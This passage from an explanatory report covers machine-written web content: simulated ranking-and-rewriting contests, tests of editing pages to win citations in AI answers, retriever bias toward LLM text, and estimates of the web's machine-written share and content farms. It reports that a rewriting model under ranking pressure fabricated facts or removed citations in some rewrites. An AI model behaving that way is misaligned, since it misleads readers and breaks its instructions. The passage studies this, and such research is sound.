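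In each round, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the texts for a query five times in shuffled order, and the program averages the rankings. A statistical model compares the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings, citations and similarity to the query, and picks the five most strongly associated with winning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then rewrites about 29% of the losing texts, chosen at random, to bring them closer to the winners' average on those five features. At the start and every five rounds after that, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 grades the texts from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, completeness and usefulness. A text's quality score is the average of these three grades.

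The main result is a correlation between a text's closeness to the winning profile and its quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the texts in the same order, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Mean quality at start | Mean quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
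| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debates | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Rewriting for rank made the winning features a poorer guide to quality. The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, and fell most for web questions. The texts did not generally get worse. Mean quality rose in retail, dropped noticeably in books and barely changed in news and debates.

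Even the highest starting correlation, 0.202, was weak, so a text's closeness to the winning profile revealed little about its quality. An owner deciding whether to pay for checking would see little reward for it in these rankings, and even less after 20 rounds. The decline was also uneven. In news, the correlation was higher after 15 rounds, at 0.191, than at the start, and then dropped to 0.060.

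Repeated rewriting might weaken the correlation whatever its aim. To test this, Gao and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite texts toward randomly chosen targets in three domains, with three seeds each. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debates and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the targets came from the ranking. This suggests that imitating winners weakens the correlation more than rewriting alone does. The comparison is rough, however, because the correlation for debates before any rewriting was 0.104 in the main runs and 0.009 in the control, a gap larger than the 0.065 decline in the main runs.

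#### Could the rewriters invent facts?

CHASE cannot show whether ranking pressure makes authors invent things, because it instructs its rewriting model to preserve every factual claim and add no new facts, statistics or quotes. A site owner who cares only about rank would have no reason to include such a rule.

Some of the other instructions conflict with that rule. When the winners have more citations, the model is advised to add references such as "according to [source]", and when they have more quotations, to add quotations from experts. If the original text names no sources, the model can follow that advice only by breaking the rule.

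Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 3,472 rewrites with the versions they came from. It found fabrication in 3.4%, a removed citation in 2.3% and a removed quotation in 2.1%. The share that passed every check rose from 90.3% in the earliest audited round to 96.4% in round 15.

A small risk of fabrication in each rewrite can add up. A text that never wins has a 29% chance of being rewritten in each of 20 rounds, so it averages nearly six rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 3.4% chance of adding a fabrication, about 18% of such texts would gain at least one. Later audits would not catch it, because they compare each rewrite only with the version just before it. The published rates also don't separate rewrites meant to win citations from those that changed, for example, the number of paragraphs, so they can't be used to measure what the ranking contributed.

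The quality grades might not reflect such errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each text using only the query and the text itself, without sources to check it against, and factual accuracy made up only a third of the grade. Three people also graded 60 of the texts, and their grades correlated moderately with the model's (0.58).

#### Citations and rank

In some domains, texts with more evidence, measured by features such as citations, were less likely to be among the winners after the statistical model controlled for the other features. Gao and colleagues warn that this does not establish that citing a source lowers a text's rank. The association holds only for these documents and these 25 features, and texts with many citations may differ in some other way that the features miss. A better test is to add citations to a text and see whether its position changes. If citations did lower rank, careful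 authors would be at a disadvantage, and a farm imitating winners would have a reason to remove its sources.

### Whether editing for AI answers works

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test in *C-SEO Bench*, a study of generative engine optimization, which means editing pages so that AI answers use or cite them. Aggarwal and colleagues had reported in 2024 that adding statistics, quotations and citations could make a page considerably more visible in such answers.

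Puerto and colleagues tested nine editing methods on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains, which CHASE later borrowed. GPT-4o-mini edited a document, and either the same model or Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote an answer from the edited document and its rivals. The researchers then counted how many places the edit moved the document up or down in the answer's citation order.

Only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain brought a statistically significant gain, and all three involved shopping for retail products or video games. No method brought a significant gain in question answering, the task closest to a reference page's. Adding citations barely changed a document's rank, moving it by 0.03 places on web questions and −0.15 on debates. Adding statistics lowered its rank by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates.

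The order in which the answering model received the documents mattered much more. Putting a document first raised it by 0.87 places on web questions and 2.77 in retail. Since a search engine usually sets that order, a site owner who wants citations in AI answers still has to rank well in ordinary search.

The two papers disagree largely because they measured different things. Aggarwal and colleagues' 2024 paper mainly counted how many words of an answer were devoted to a page, whereas Puerto and colleagues measured how early the answer cited it. A page can therefore get more words in an answer without being cited earlier. Both measures matter to a site's owner, but neither counts visits to the site.

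These results are some evidence against the worry that AI answers reward fabrication, because a site owner who padded a definition with made-up figures would have gained nothing. They do not show that the models could tell that the figures were false, since nobody compared true additions with false ones. Both answering models are also two years old and were small even for their time.

Even the successful methods helped less as more authors used them. The first retail seller to add a summary written for language models moved up by about a third of a place, but the gain shrank toward zero as all ten sellers adopted the method. One document can rise only if another falls, so everyone does the extra work of editing and the order stays much the same.

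### Publishers competing for attribution

AI answers also change the contest itself, because the competing pages help to shape the text against which the system judges them. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model this by treating each document, question and answer as a point in space. The answer is a weighted average of the retrieved documents and the platform's own knowledge. Each publisher receives

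payoff = share of attribution − *λ* × distance from the original document

*λ* (lambda) sets how much a publisher minds departing from what it originally wanted to say. Publishers take turns moving to any point that leaves them better off, and the question is whether they ever stop moving.

That depends on how the platform shares out attribution. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the document closest to the answer gets everything, so a tiny move can win or lose the whole prize. In simulations with five publishers, the contest almost never settled. Under a linear rule, a publisher's share depends on how much closer to the answer it is than its rivals:

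share = 1/*n* + *m* × (rivals' average distance − own distance)

With five publishers (*n* = 5) and *m* = 0.2, a document at distance 0.1 whose rivals average 0.3 gets a share of 0.24, only slightly more than an equal one-fifth share, so its publisher has little to gain from another rewrite. Dekel and colleagues prove that this contest always settles if the answer draws on every publisher's document. It isn't guaranteed to settle when the system first retrieves a few documents and ignores the rest, as systems that search the web do.

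Stability can be worse for readers. The winner-takes-all rule usually produced more relevant answers and citations than the more stable rules, although publishers lost more by rewriting under it. Giving publishers' documents more weight in the answer made the answer less relevant to the question.

The model measures relevance as closeness in space, so a false answer to the right question can score perfectly. The only constraint on a publisher is *λ*, the weight it puts on staying close to its original text. A medical society that wants to give particular advice would have a high *λ*, because changing the advice would defeat the purpose of publishing. A content farm has no message to protect, so its *λ* is close to zero and it has little reason to stay near its original text, whether or not that text was accurate.

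### Whether retrieval systems prefer machine-written text

A content farm might also gain rank without deliberate editing if search software favors the way language models write. Many systems choose candidate pages with a neural retriever, which turns the query and every page into lists of numbers and picks the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that mainstream retrievers of this type ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with a similar meaning, an effect they called source bias.

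*Perplexity Trap* (2025) traces the effect to retrievers overrating documents with low perplexity, meaning those whose words a language model can easily predict. AI detectors look for the same predictability, so the trait that makes a page easier to detect may also help it in retrieval.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human and machine-written versions of the same texts from two collections, one of scientific claims and one of questions people had asked Google. Before retrievers were trained on examples of relevant passages, the direction and size of their preference varied by collection. Training on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries with relevant passages, consistently shifted the rankings toward machine-written text. Training on machine-written text produced a strong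 preference for it.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes this bias toward LLM-generated text to the retrievers' training examples. In those examples, surface features such as fluency are correlated with relevance, so the retriever learns to treat them as signs of relevance. Language models produce those features easily. The bias is therefore avoidable, but an engineer who trains a retriever in the usual way may introduce it without noticing.

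The two versions of each text in these tests mean much the same thing, so the preference is for a style of writing, not for errors. It could still hurt careful human writers. Somebody could run an accurate page through a language model and outrank the original with the copy, and an unchecked machine-written entry might start ahead of a checked human-written one. Live search engines also use links, clicks and other signals, which could cancel this advantage or add to it.

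## Measurements of how much of the web is machine-written

If search software favors machine-written text, the effect on readers depends partly on how much of that text there is. In 2026, three groups of researchers used the same archive to estimate the machine-written share and got about 10%, 24% and 50%. All three figures could be roughly right because they cover different sets of pages, none of which is limited to reference pages.

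The archive is Common Crawl, a nonprofit project that copies a large sample of the web about once a month. It largely misses pages behind logins and paywalls, and sites that block its software.

### Three estimates from one archive

The lowest figure, 10% of pages in July 2026, comes from the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and scored them from 0 (human) to 1 (machine) with Open Pangram, a free AI detector from Pangram Labs. They counted pages that scored at least 0.2, which includes human texts that a language model has substantially edited.

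Many pages in the archive are older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release in November 2022, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% as machine-written, the same share that Dolezal and colleagues found for new sites in a different archive. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these are not a random sample. If the 35% held for all recent pages, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of older ones, recent pages would make up only about a quarter of the July crawl. That seems low more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, so dated pages, many of which are presumably articles and blog posts, probably contain more machine text than other recent pages.

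Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used detectors to score 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, or about 80 words, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that a language model had written or edited text on 23.6% of the remaining pages in August 2026. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

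*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, gives the highest figure. It covers 55,400 English articles, including list-style ones, of at least 100 words published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite generally counted an article as machine-written if a detector attributed most of it to AI, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The machine-written share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

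| Study | Pages counted | What counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | Written or substantially edited by AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Written or substantially edited by AI | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, 500 characters or more | Written or edited by AI | August 2026 | 23.6% |
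| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, 500 characters or more | Written or edited by AI | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Graphite | New English articles, 100 words or more | Mostly AI | January to March 2026 | 49.9% |

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The pages that a detector flags include the machine-written pages it catches and the human pages it gets wrong. If *p* is the true share of machine-written pages, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then

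flagged = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, has a false positive rate of 1% and catches half of all machine text:

(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 0.09 / 0.49 ≈ 0.18

The true share of machine-written pages is about 18%, or 184 out of 1,000. The detector flags 92 of them and eight human-written pages, for a total of 100.

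Bestvater and colleagues did not correct their figure in this way. Their data provide an estimate of *f*, since Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Estimating *s* is harder because it requires texts known to be machine-written, and nobody has a good collection of ordinary web pages labeled like that. Visokay and colleagues used collections built for testing detectors. Open Pangram detected 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with current models. It detected 72% of fully machine-written English texts in an older collection, but only 36% of machine-written texts in other languages.

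| Share of machine text caught | True share if 10% of pages are flagged |
|---|---|
| 94% | 10% |
| 72% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 36% | 26% |

Pew's pages are all in English, so the first two rows probably apply best to them. Counting missed texts would then raise Pew's estimate to 13% at most, still far below Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% for English.

Visokay and colleagues applied a version of this correction with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as mostly false positives, since few people were publishing machine-written text then. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the older English-only web pages in their sample and 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates were causing them.

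The published range for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow because the estimate relies largely on one detector, Open Pangram. The study also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but according to the study's model it was close to useless there. In recent crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the detector's error rates have changed. A rise in flagged pages after 2022 could mean that there is more machine text or that the detector is mislabeling more human text. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates shifted once, when language models came into wide use, and then stayed constant. Most variations on their model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. But when they let the false positive rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate ranged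 from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

If Graphite's error rates are right, correcting for them would barely change its estimate. Its three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. They missed at most 2%, on average, of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. However, Graphite did not test machine-written drafts that a person had edited. If the detectors miss a fifth of all machine-written articles, the share among new articles is about 62% instead of 50%.

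### Why the estimates differ

The two English figures, 10% and 32.8%, come from crawls a month apart and rely mainly on the same detector. Much of the difference comes from which pages the researchers kept. Across all crawls, 58% of archived pages passed Visokay and colleagues' length test. If the same share of English pages passed, and none of the excluded pages contain machine text, 32.8% of the longer pages equals 19% of all English pages.

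Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they kept the short ones and did not first extract the main text. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but Pew's figure is 10%, which is below the range. Pew may have used a stricter cut-off, since Open Pangram flagged about 1% of old pages in its study, against 4.5% in Visokay and colleagues' study. A stricter cut-off also misses more machine text, which might explain some of the remaining gap. The comparison of old pages exaggerates the difference, though, because Visokay and colleagues deliberately sampled many pages from well-linked sites, where false positives were more common.

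Even among the pages they kept, they found machine text on 30.2% of those with 300 words or more, but on only 15.2% of those with fewer than 150. Any minimum length is therefore likely to raise the estimate.

Accounting for language lowers Visokay and colleagues' overall estimate from 32.8% to 23.6%, since most pages in the archive are not purely English. The language adjustment is also the least certain part of the estimate. They calibrated the detector for other languages on texts from 2023-era models, and none of these texts were in French, Spanish or Japanese. Under reasonable variations of their model, the estimated machine-written share of pages without English ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%.

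Graphite's figure is higher mainly because it covers new articles, while the archive still holds a lot of older writing. Pew's 35% also excludes older pages, but it averages over everything since November 2022, including the months when few people used language models, and it counts dated pages that are not articles.

Where studies draw the line between writing and editing explains less of the difference between their estimates than one might expect. Graphite uses the strictest definition of machine-written text but reports the highest share. Few of its articles seemed to mix human and machine writing. Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of them, and GPTZero, another detector, labeled 6.4% as mixed. But detectors are not very good at measuring mixtures. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a language model had written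 less than a quarter of the text.

Counting sites instead of pages can give a very different result. If 99 small sites have 20 human-written pages each and one content farm has 2,000 machine-written pages, about half of all the pages are machine-written, but only 1% of the sites are machine-dominant. The study by He and Govindan counts sites, so its results are not directly comparable with any figure in the table.

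### The least-linked sites

Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites by PageRank, a score that rises when many other sites link to a site, especially if those sites have high scores too. Their top tier contains about 900 sites, including Yahoo, Harvard and the Internet Archive. The two lowest of the six tiers contain 99% of all sites and 70.5% of the pages.

The two lowest tiers supplied 78.8% of the growth in machine text between December 2021 and August 2026, or 17.1 of the 21.7 percentage points. Most of that reflects their size, since they would have supplied around 70% if machine text had spread evenly. But it spread faster there, and with the mix of pages held constant, its share rose by 24 points in those tiers and by 16 points in the others. By August 2026 the share ranged from 11.6% in the top tier to 27.5% in the bottom one, and differences in language, length and type of web address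 explain very little of that gap.

Klein and Leffler's model of reputation would predict this, since the owner of an obscure site has less to lose. Web addresses show a similar pattern. Visokay and colleagues found machine text on 29.5% of pages with .com addresses, but on about 6% of pages with the .edu and .gov addresses used by American universities and government. Bestvater and colleagues' uncorrected figures for 2026 are about 9% and 1%.

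Links are a poor measure of reputation, however. The lowest tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. Such businesses may be well known to their customers and use a language model because their staff dislike writing. They are not content farms, which Visokay and colleagues did not count separately. A content farm can also buy links, as SAPE's customers do, or publish on a large platform, where its pages may receive the platform's tier. Common Crawl has changed its methods to combat link spam, and this may keep some content farms out of the sample.

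The finding suggests that machine text makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what exists. Over the whole period, the top tier held 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of the total PageRank, an estimate of how often someone clicking links at random would land on a page. Weighting pages by PageRank would lower the 23.6%. But many readers of reference pages arrive from a search engine, and someone who searches for a rare word may find only content farms.

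### A plateau and an acceleration

The machine-written share that Graphite measured has been level since early 2025, which Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* presented as a sign that machine-written text had leveled off. Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that.

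A constant share of new pages can still raise the share of all pages, because new pages gradually replace or outnumber old ones. In rough terms,

yearly growth = turnover × (share among new pages − share among all pages)

where turnover is the fraction of the archive that consists of pages added in the past year. This makes it possible to test whether the two results fit together, using Visokay and colleagues' figures for English-only pages and treating Graphite's share as typical of all new English pages.

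The machine-written share of all English-only pages rose from about 16% in January 2025 to 33% in August 2026, averaging about 24%. Among new pages the share was 50%, which is 26 points above that average. The share among all pages grew by 10.8 points a year, and dividing this by the 26-point gap implies a turnover of about 42% a year.

In the earlier period, the machine-written share of all English-only pages rose from about 3% to 16% and averaged about 9%. The share Graphite measured among new articles was still climbing and averaged roughly 35%. The gap was about 26 points, as in the later period, so at the same turnover the share of all pages should have grown about as fast, but it grew only 6.7 points a year.

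The plateau is compatible with a rising total, but it does not explain why the total rose faster. Turnover may have increased from about 26% to 42% because cheap writing let owners publish many more pages. Machine text may also have spread faster on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions, undated guides and old pages that owners rewrote with a language model. Neither study shows how much each contributed.

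The acceleration could also be an artifact of the detector, since the pilot with gradually drifting error rates showed machine text declining late in the period. Pew's uncorrected figures are some evidence against this. The share of .com pages that Open Pangram flagged rose by 1.7 percentage points between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and by 3.9 points over the following year. But Pew used the same detector, so a growing tendency to flag human text would affect both studies.

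Bestvater and colleagues also counted stylistic habits that language models are known for, which does not require a detector. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 6.3 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2025 to 11.2 a year later. But words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", were about as common in early 2026 as in early 2024. The rise in em dashes is consistent with machine-written text spreading faster, while the steady vocabulary is consistent with a plateau. Newer models may use these words less, so this evidence is too weak to show which is happening.

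### Counts of content farms

NewsGuard counts sites, and only those that publish news and information. It announced in March 2026 that it had identified 3,006 "AI Content Farms", more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month (NewsGuard, 2026). A site qualifies if AI produces a substantial portion of its content, it does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. Pangram's detector picks out candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts review them to remove false positives. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's public tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that nobody is exercising significant oversight.

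This definition is both narrower and broader than the economic one. It excludes a machine-written glossary that is labeled as such, even if it earns money from advertising and is full of errors. It includes 358 sites that NewsGuard links to a pro-Russian influence operation, whose purpose is to spread propaganda.

*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reported in July that NewsGuard's list had reached 3,749 sites in 16 languages. If that count was current, the list had grown by about 185 sites a month since March, well below the announced rate. Either fewer new sites were appearing, NewsGuard was adding them more slowly, or the count was already a few months old.

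NewsGuard's list is incomplete. Jordaan writes mainly about Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist who has found 15,000 machine-written news sites in French alone, four times NewsGuard's total for all languages. Manach checks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists, who owns the web address and which other sites share the same advertising account, rather than using AI detectors, which he thinks make too many mistakes. These checks can reveal a whole network once he has found one site in it, and he attributes more than three-quarters of the sites to fewer than 300 publishers.

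A count of sites, such as Manach's list, can't be converted into a share of reading. Médiamétrie, a French audience-measurement company, found that the 250 machine-written news sites recommended most often reached 23 million people in April 2026. The other 14,750 or so on the list may have had few readers.

### Shared detectors and commercial interests

The estimates are less independent than they look because Pangram was involved in all of them. Pew used its free detector, as did Visokay and colleagues. Graphite used its commercial detector as one of three, NewsGuard built its system with the company, and Dolezal and colleagues also used Pangram. If Pangram tends to miss a certain kind of machine-written text, most of these studies will miss it too.

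Pew checked its results against another Pangram product, Pangram 3.3, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. Because each detector flagged only a few percent of pages, they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. Related detectors also tend to miss the same texts. On one collection of machine-written texts, Visokay and colleagues found that the newer Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those Open Pangram had caught. Graphite's other two detectors, from Copyleaks and GPTZero, showed a trend similar to Pangram's, which is better evidence that the trend is real.

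Pangram sells software that detects machine-written text, so it benefits when people worry about such text and trust software to find it. It gave Visokay and colleagues free use of its commercial detector, though they state that the company did not direct their decisions or review the paper before release. NewsGuard licenses its list to advertisers, who have more reason to buy it if the problem is large and growing. Graphite, which sells advice on attracting visitors from search engines, suggests that the plateau occurred because publishers found that machine-written articles do badly in search. That may be true, but the explanation also favors Graphite's business, since its clients could otherwise generate their own articles.

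### No separate figure for reference pages

None of these studies gives a separate figure for definitions, glossary entries, how-to guides or explainers. They also differ in which reference pages they could include. A dated explainer of 800 words could be in all three samples from Common Crawl. A 60-word glossary entry could be in only Pew's, because it is too short for the other two. The sites that published the seven definitions of lrtsjerk would probably not have been on NewsGuard's list unless they also looked like news outlets.

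Researchers can count pages of one type when they have a complete list of them. Press releases are easy to count because companies send them to a few distributors. In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, written for Pangram, Aerts (2026) reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI-generated text in June 2026. Visokay and colleagues also mention a 2024 study of new English Wikipedia articles. These are reference pages, but volunteers write them and Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising.

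No distributor has a list of the web's glossaries. A researcher could instead have software sort a sample of Common Crawl pages by type, as Graphite did to find its articles, and then run a detector on the definitions and guides. The researcher would need to test the detector separately on reference pages from before 2022. Many definitions are short and conventionally worded, so a detector might flag human-written ones, as He and Govindan's system flagged the Bible.

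## Audits of search results and site code

The shares in Common Crawl do not show how often people looking something up land on a machine-written page, because a search engine shows only a handful of pages at a time. To measure this for the kind of questions that reference pages answer, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 titles from wikiHow, a large site of how-to guides, between February and August 2025. The results Bing supplies to software matched those on its website, unlike Google's.

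For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the top 10 results led to a machine-dominant site, meaning one whose prose is mostly machine-written. For the top 20, the figure was 63.5%.

### Scoring sites instead of pages

An AI detector is less reliable on one page than on a whole site. With a single cut-off score, the detector Binoculars caught only 87% of the pages on machine-dominant sites. If it misses the other 13% at random and each site is classified by the majority result from 15 pages, it will miss about one machine-dominant site in 4,500.

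DeGenTWeb, a system by He and Govindan, samples pages from a site and extracts their main text. It drops pages that are not in English, have fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words), consist mostly of lists or fragments, or repeat text from elsewhere on the site. If 15 pages remain, Binoculars scores each one, and the system finds the score below which 10% of the pages fall, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. It multiplies each of these nine scores by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.

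The system learned its weights from sites of known origin. The human-written examples were 10,000 sites archived in 2014. The machine-dominant examples were 1,172 sites on which language models had replaced the main text of every sampled page, working only from a short description of each page. In nine out of ten trials, the system's error rates were no higher than those in the table.

| Setup | Human sites wrongly flagged | Machine-dominant sites missed |
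|---|---|---|
| One page per site, all filters | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 pages per site, English filter only | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| 15 pages per site, all filters | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The system missed slightly more of the sites that commercial website builders generated in April 2025 (2.2% for Wix and 2.6% for B12). It flagged only 0.61% of sites where a language model had just polished human writing. The 1.5% error rate is still about 70 times what random mistakes would produce, presumably because pages on one site share a subject and a language model, so the detector tends to fail on many of them together.

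False positives may be more common on recent sites than on those from 2014. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) reports a pilot study in which an earlier version of the system flagged 1.22% of sites archived entirely before ChatGPT's release. Even at that rate, fewer than one in ten flags among Bing's results would be wrong.

### What the counts leave out

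False negatives are a bigger problem. The system missed 67 new Wix sites. He and Govindan also generated seven sites with each of nine language models from 2026. The system missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It missed between 0% and 29% of the sites by each of the other three models. Replacing Binoculars with the best free alternative still left 43% of the new Wix sites undetected.

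This failure probably distorts the trend in the study's other sample, 117,069 sites from Common Crawl. Among sites that first appear there in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were machine-dominant. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026. The decline may be real, but a detector that fails on newer models would also produce it. He and Govindan therefore treat their counts as lower bounds. The Bing searches predate all nine models, so this weakness affects them less.

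Another reason the Bing figures are lower bounds is that sites yielding fewer than 15 usable pages count as not machine-dominant. Of the 59,046 sites in the results, only 18,169, or 31%, yielded enough pages. A glossary of 60-word definitions would count as not machine-dominant even if a machine wrote all of it, because its pages are too short to be usable.

Counts of machine-dominant sites can also miss sites that changed how they produce text partway through. Among Common Crawl sites with enough dated pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14.0% had clearly more machine-like text afterward. Shuffling the dates produced such a shift on only 1% of the sites. Many of the sites that shifted still have too much human writing to count as machine-dominant.

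### Rank and old addresses

Of the sites in Bing's results that the system could score, 13.6% were machine-dominant. They ranked slightly lower than other sites, with a median rank of 12.0 against 11.0 and an average of 11.7 against 11.2. They appeared about as often, with 6.1 results per site against 6.0. The pilot, which used 2,000 queries of the same kind, found no statistically significant difference in rank.

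So a machine-dominant site that reached the top 20 was at almost no disadvantage within it. A search engine's filtering would matter most in keeping such sites out of the top 20, and the comparison doesn't measure how many Bing had kept out.

Of the 2,470 machine-dominant sites, 1,669 had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. A third of those addresses seem to have been nearly empty or abandoned before someone reused them, compared with about 6% for other sites. CGS.org once belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

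Most of the remaining old sites had stayed in use but changed how they produced text. Binoculars flagged 5.4% of their pages from before ChatGPT's release as AI-generated, and 65.3% of those from after. On one site, every newer car-maintenance guide began with stray code formatting that chatbots often put around their output. Sites that switched also published faster. The typical one had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after the release as before, while the ratio for other sites was 0.7.

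An old web address can keep its links from other sites, which may help it rank. Someone who takes it over gets part of a reputation without spending years building it, which weakens the restraint in Klein and Leffler's model. The study by He and Govindan did not test whether old addresses ranked better, but new ones may struggle. OMR's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform at Google Search?* (2026) describes an experiment in which purely machine-written articles did well on Google at first and then fell sharply. A summary, *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, reports that the experiment put 2,000 articles on 20 new sites without links, and that 3% of the articles were still in the top 100 results by the third month. However, any new site without links might fall in the rankings, whoever wrote it.

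### How the sites earn money

To see how sites earn money, He and Govindan examined the code of up to three live pages on each of 10,070 machine-dominant sites and 13,851 others. The sites came from Common Crawl and Bing.

| Found in the site's code | Machine-dominant sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| AdSense | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ezoic, another entry-level advertising service | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Premium advertising services (Raptive, Mediavine, PubMatic or Sovrn) | 3.7% | 6.3% |
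| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Mailing-list and newsletter tools | 2.3% | 7.1% |

Machine-dominant sites were less likely than others to have mailing-list or newsletter tools, which is further evidence that they mostly make money from one-off visits. This was also true among editorial sites, the category closest to content farms, where 3.3% of machine-dominant sites had these tools, compared with 10.5% of others.

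Owners may not have chosen to rely on entry-level advertising, however. A new site has had little time to gather subscribers, and some premium services, which accept only sites they consider high-quality, may have turned some owners away. Either way, these owners probably earn less per visit, so checking a page would have to attract more extra visits to pay for itself.

Many machine-dominant sites don't depend on advertising. About 53% sell goods, services or software. A plumbing firm with machine-written advice pages, for example, earns money when a reader books a repair, and could lose customers if the advice is bad. About half of the editorial sites (1,506 of 2,933) showed neither advertisements nor commission links. Some may have hidden income, such as from advertisements that load only after a visitor accepts cookies, and others look like hobbies, new projects or abandoned sites.

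Among sites found through Bing, machine-dominant sites were about as likely as other sites to have a clear financial incentive to attract visitors. In Common Crawl, 79.6% of machine-dominant sites had such an incentive, compared with 59.9% of other sites. The gap may be absent from Bing's results because searches for how-to guides mostly bring up commercial sites, or because commercial sites rank equally well with and without machine-written text. In either case, a reader who avoided every search result with advertisements would lose human-written guides about as often as machine-written ones.

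### Sites with the same owner

An AdSense account has an identification number that appears in the code of every site it serves. Two sites with the same number earn money for the same person or company. Commission tags work similarly. Of the machine-dominant sites with such a number or tag, 17.3% shared it with another site in the study, about twice the rate for other sites (8.8%).

The largest group had 18 machine-dominant sites on subjects such as recipes, home and lifestyle. Each site covered one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each and more than 290,000 in total. At two cents per post, generating that many would cost about $5,800. Checking them would cost $29,000 if done automatically at 10 cents each, or $2.9 million if done by hand at $10 each.

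Shared advertising accounts can't reveal an owner who runs no advertisements, such as whoever is behind the 32 sites with links to SAPE members. The researchers He and Govindan found those sites by comparing their software. All 32 used the same website builder and contained the same three database query identifiers, which shows that they came from the same source code.

Similar software is usually weaker evidence of common ownership than shared accounts or tags, because many unrelated owners choose the same popular tools. The researchers found 270 groups of machine-dominant sites with matching software, but only 36 groups also shared an account number, email address or custom page footer. Owners also mix production methods. Of the 85 groups with shared accounts or tags, 24 included sites that were not machine-dominant.

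### Audits of Google

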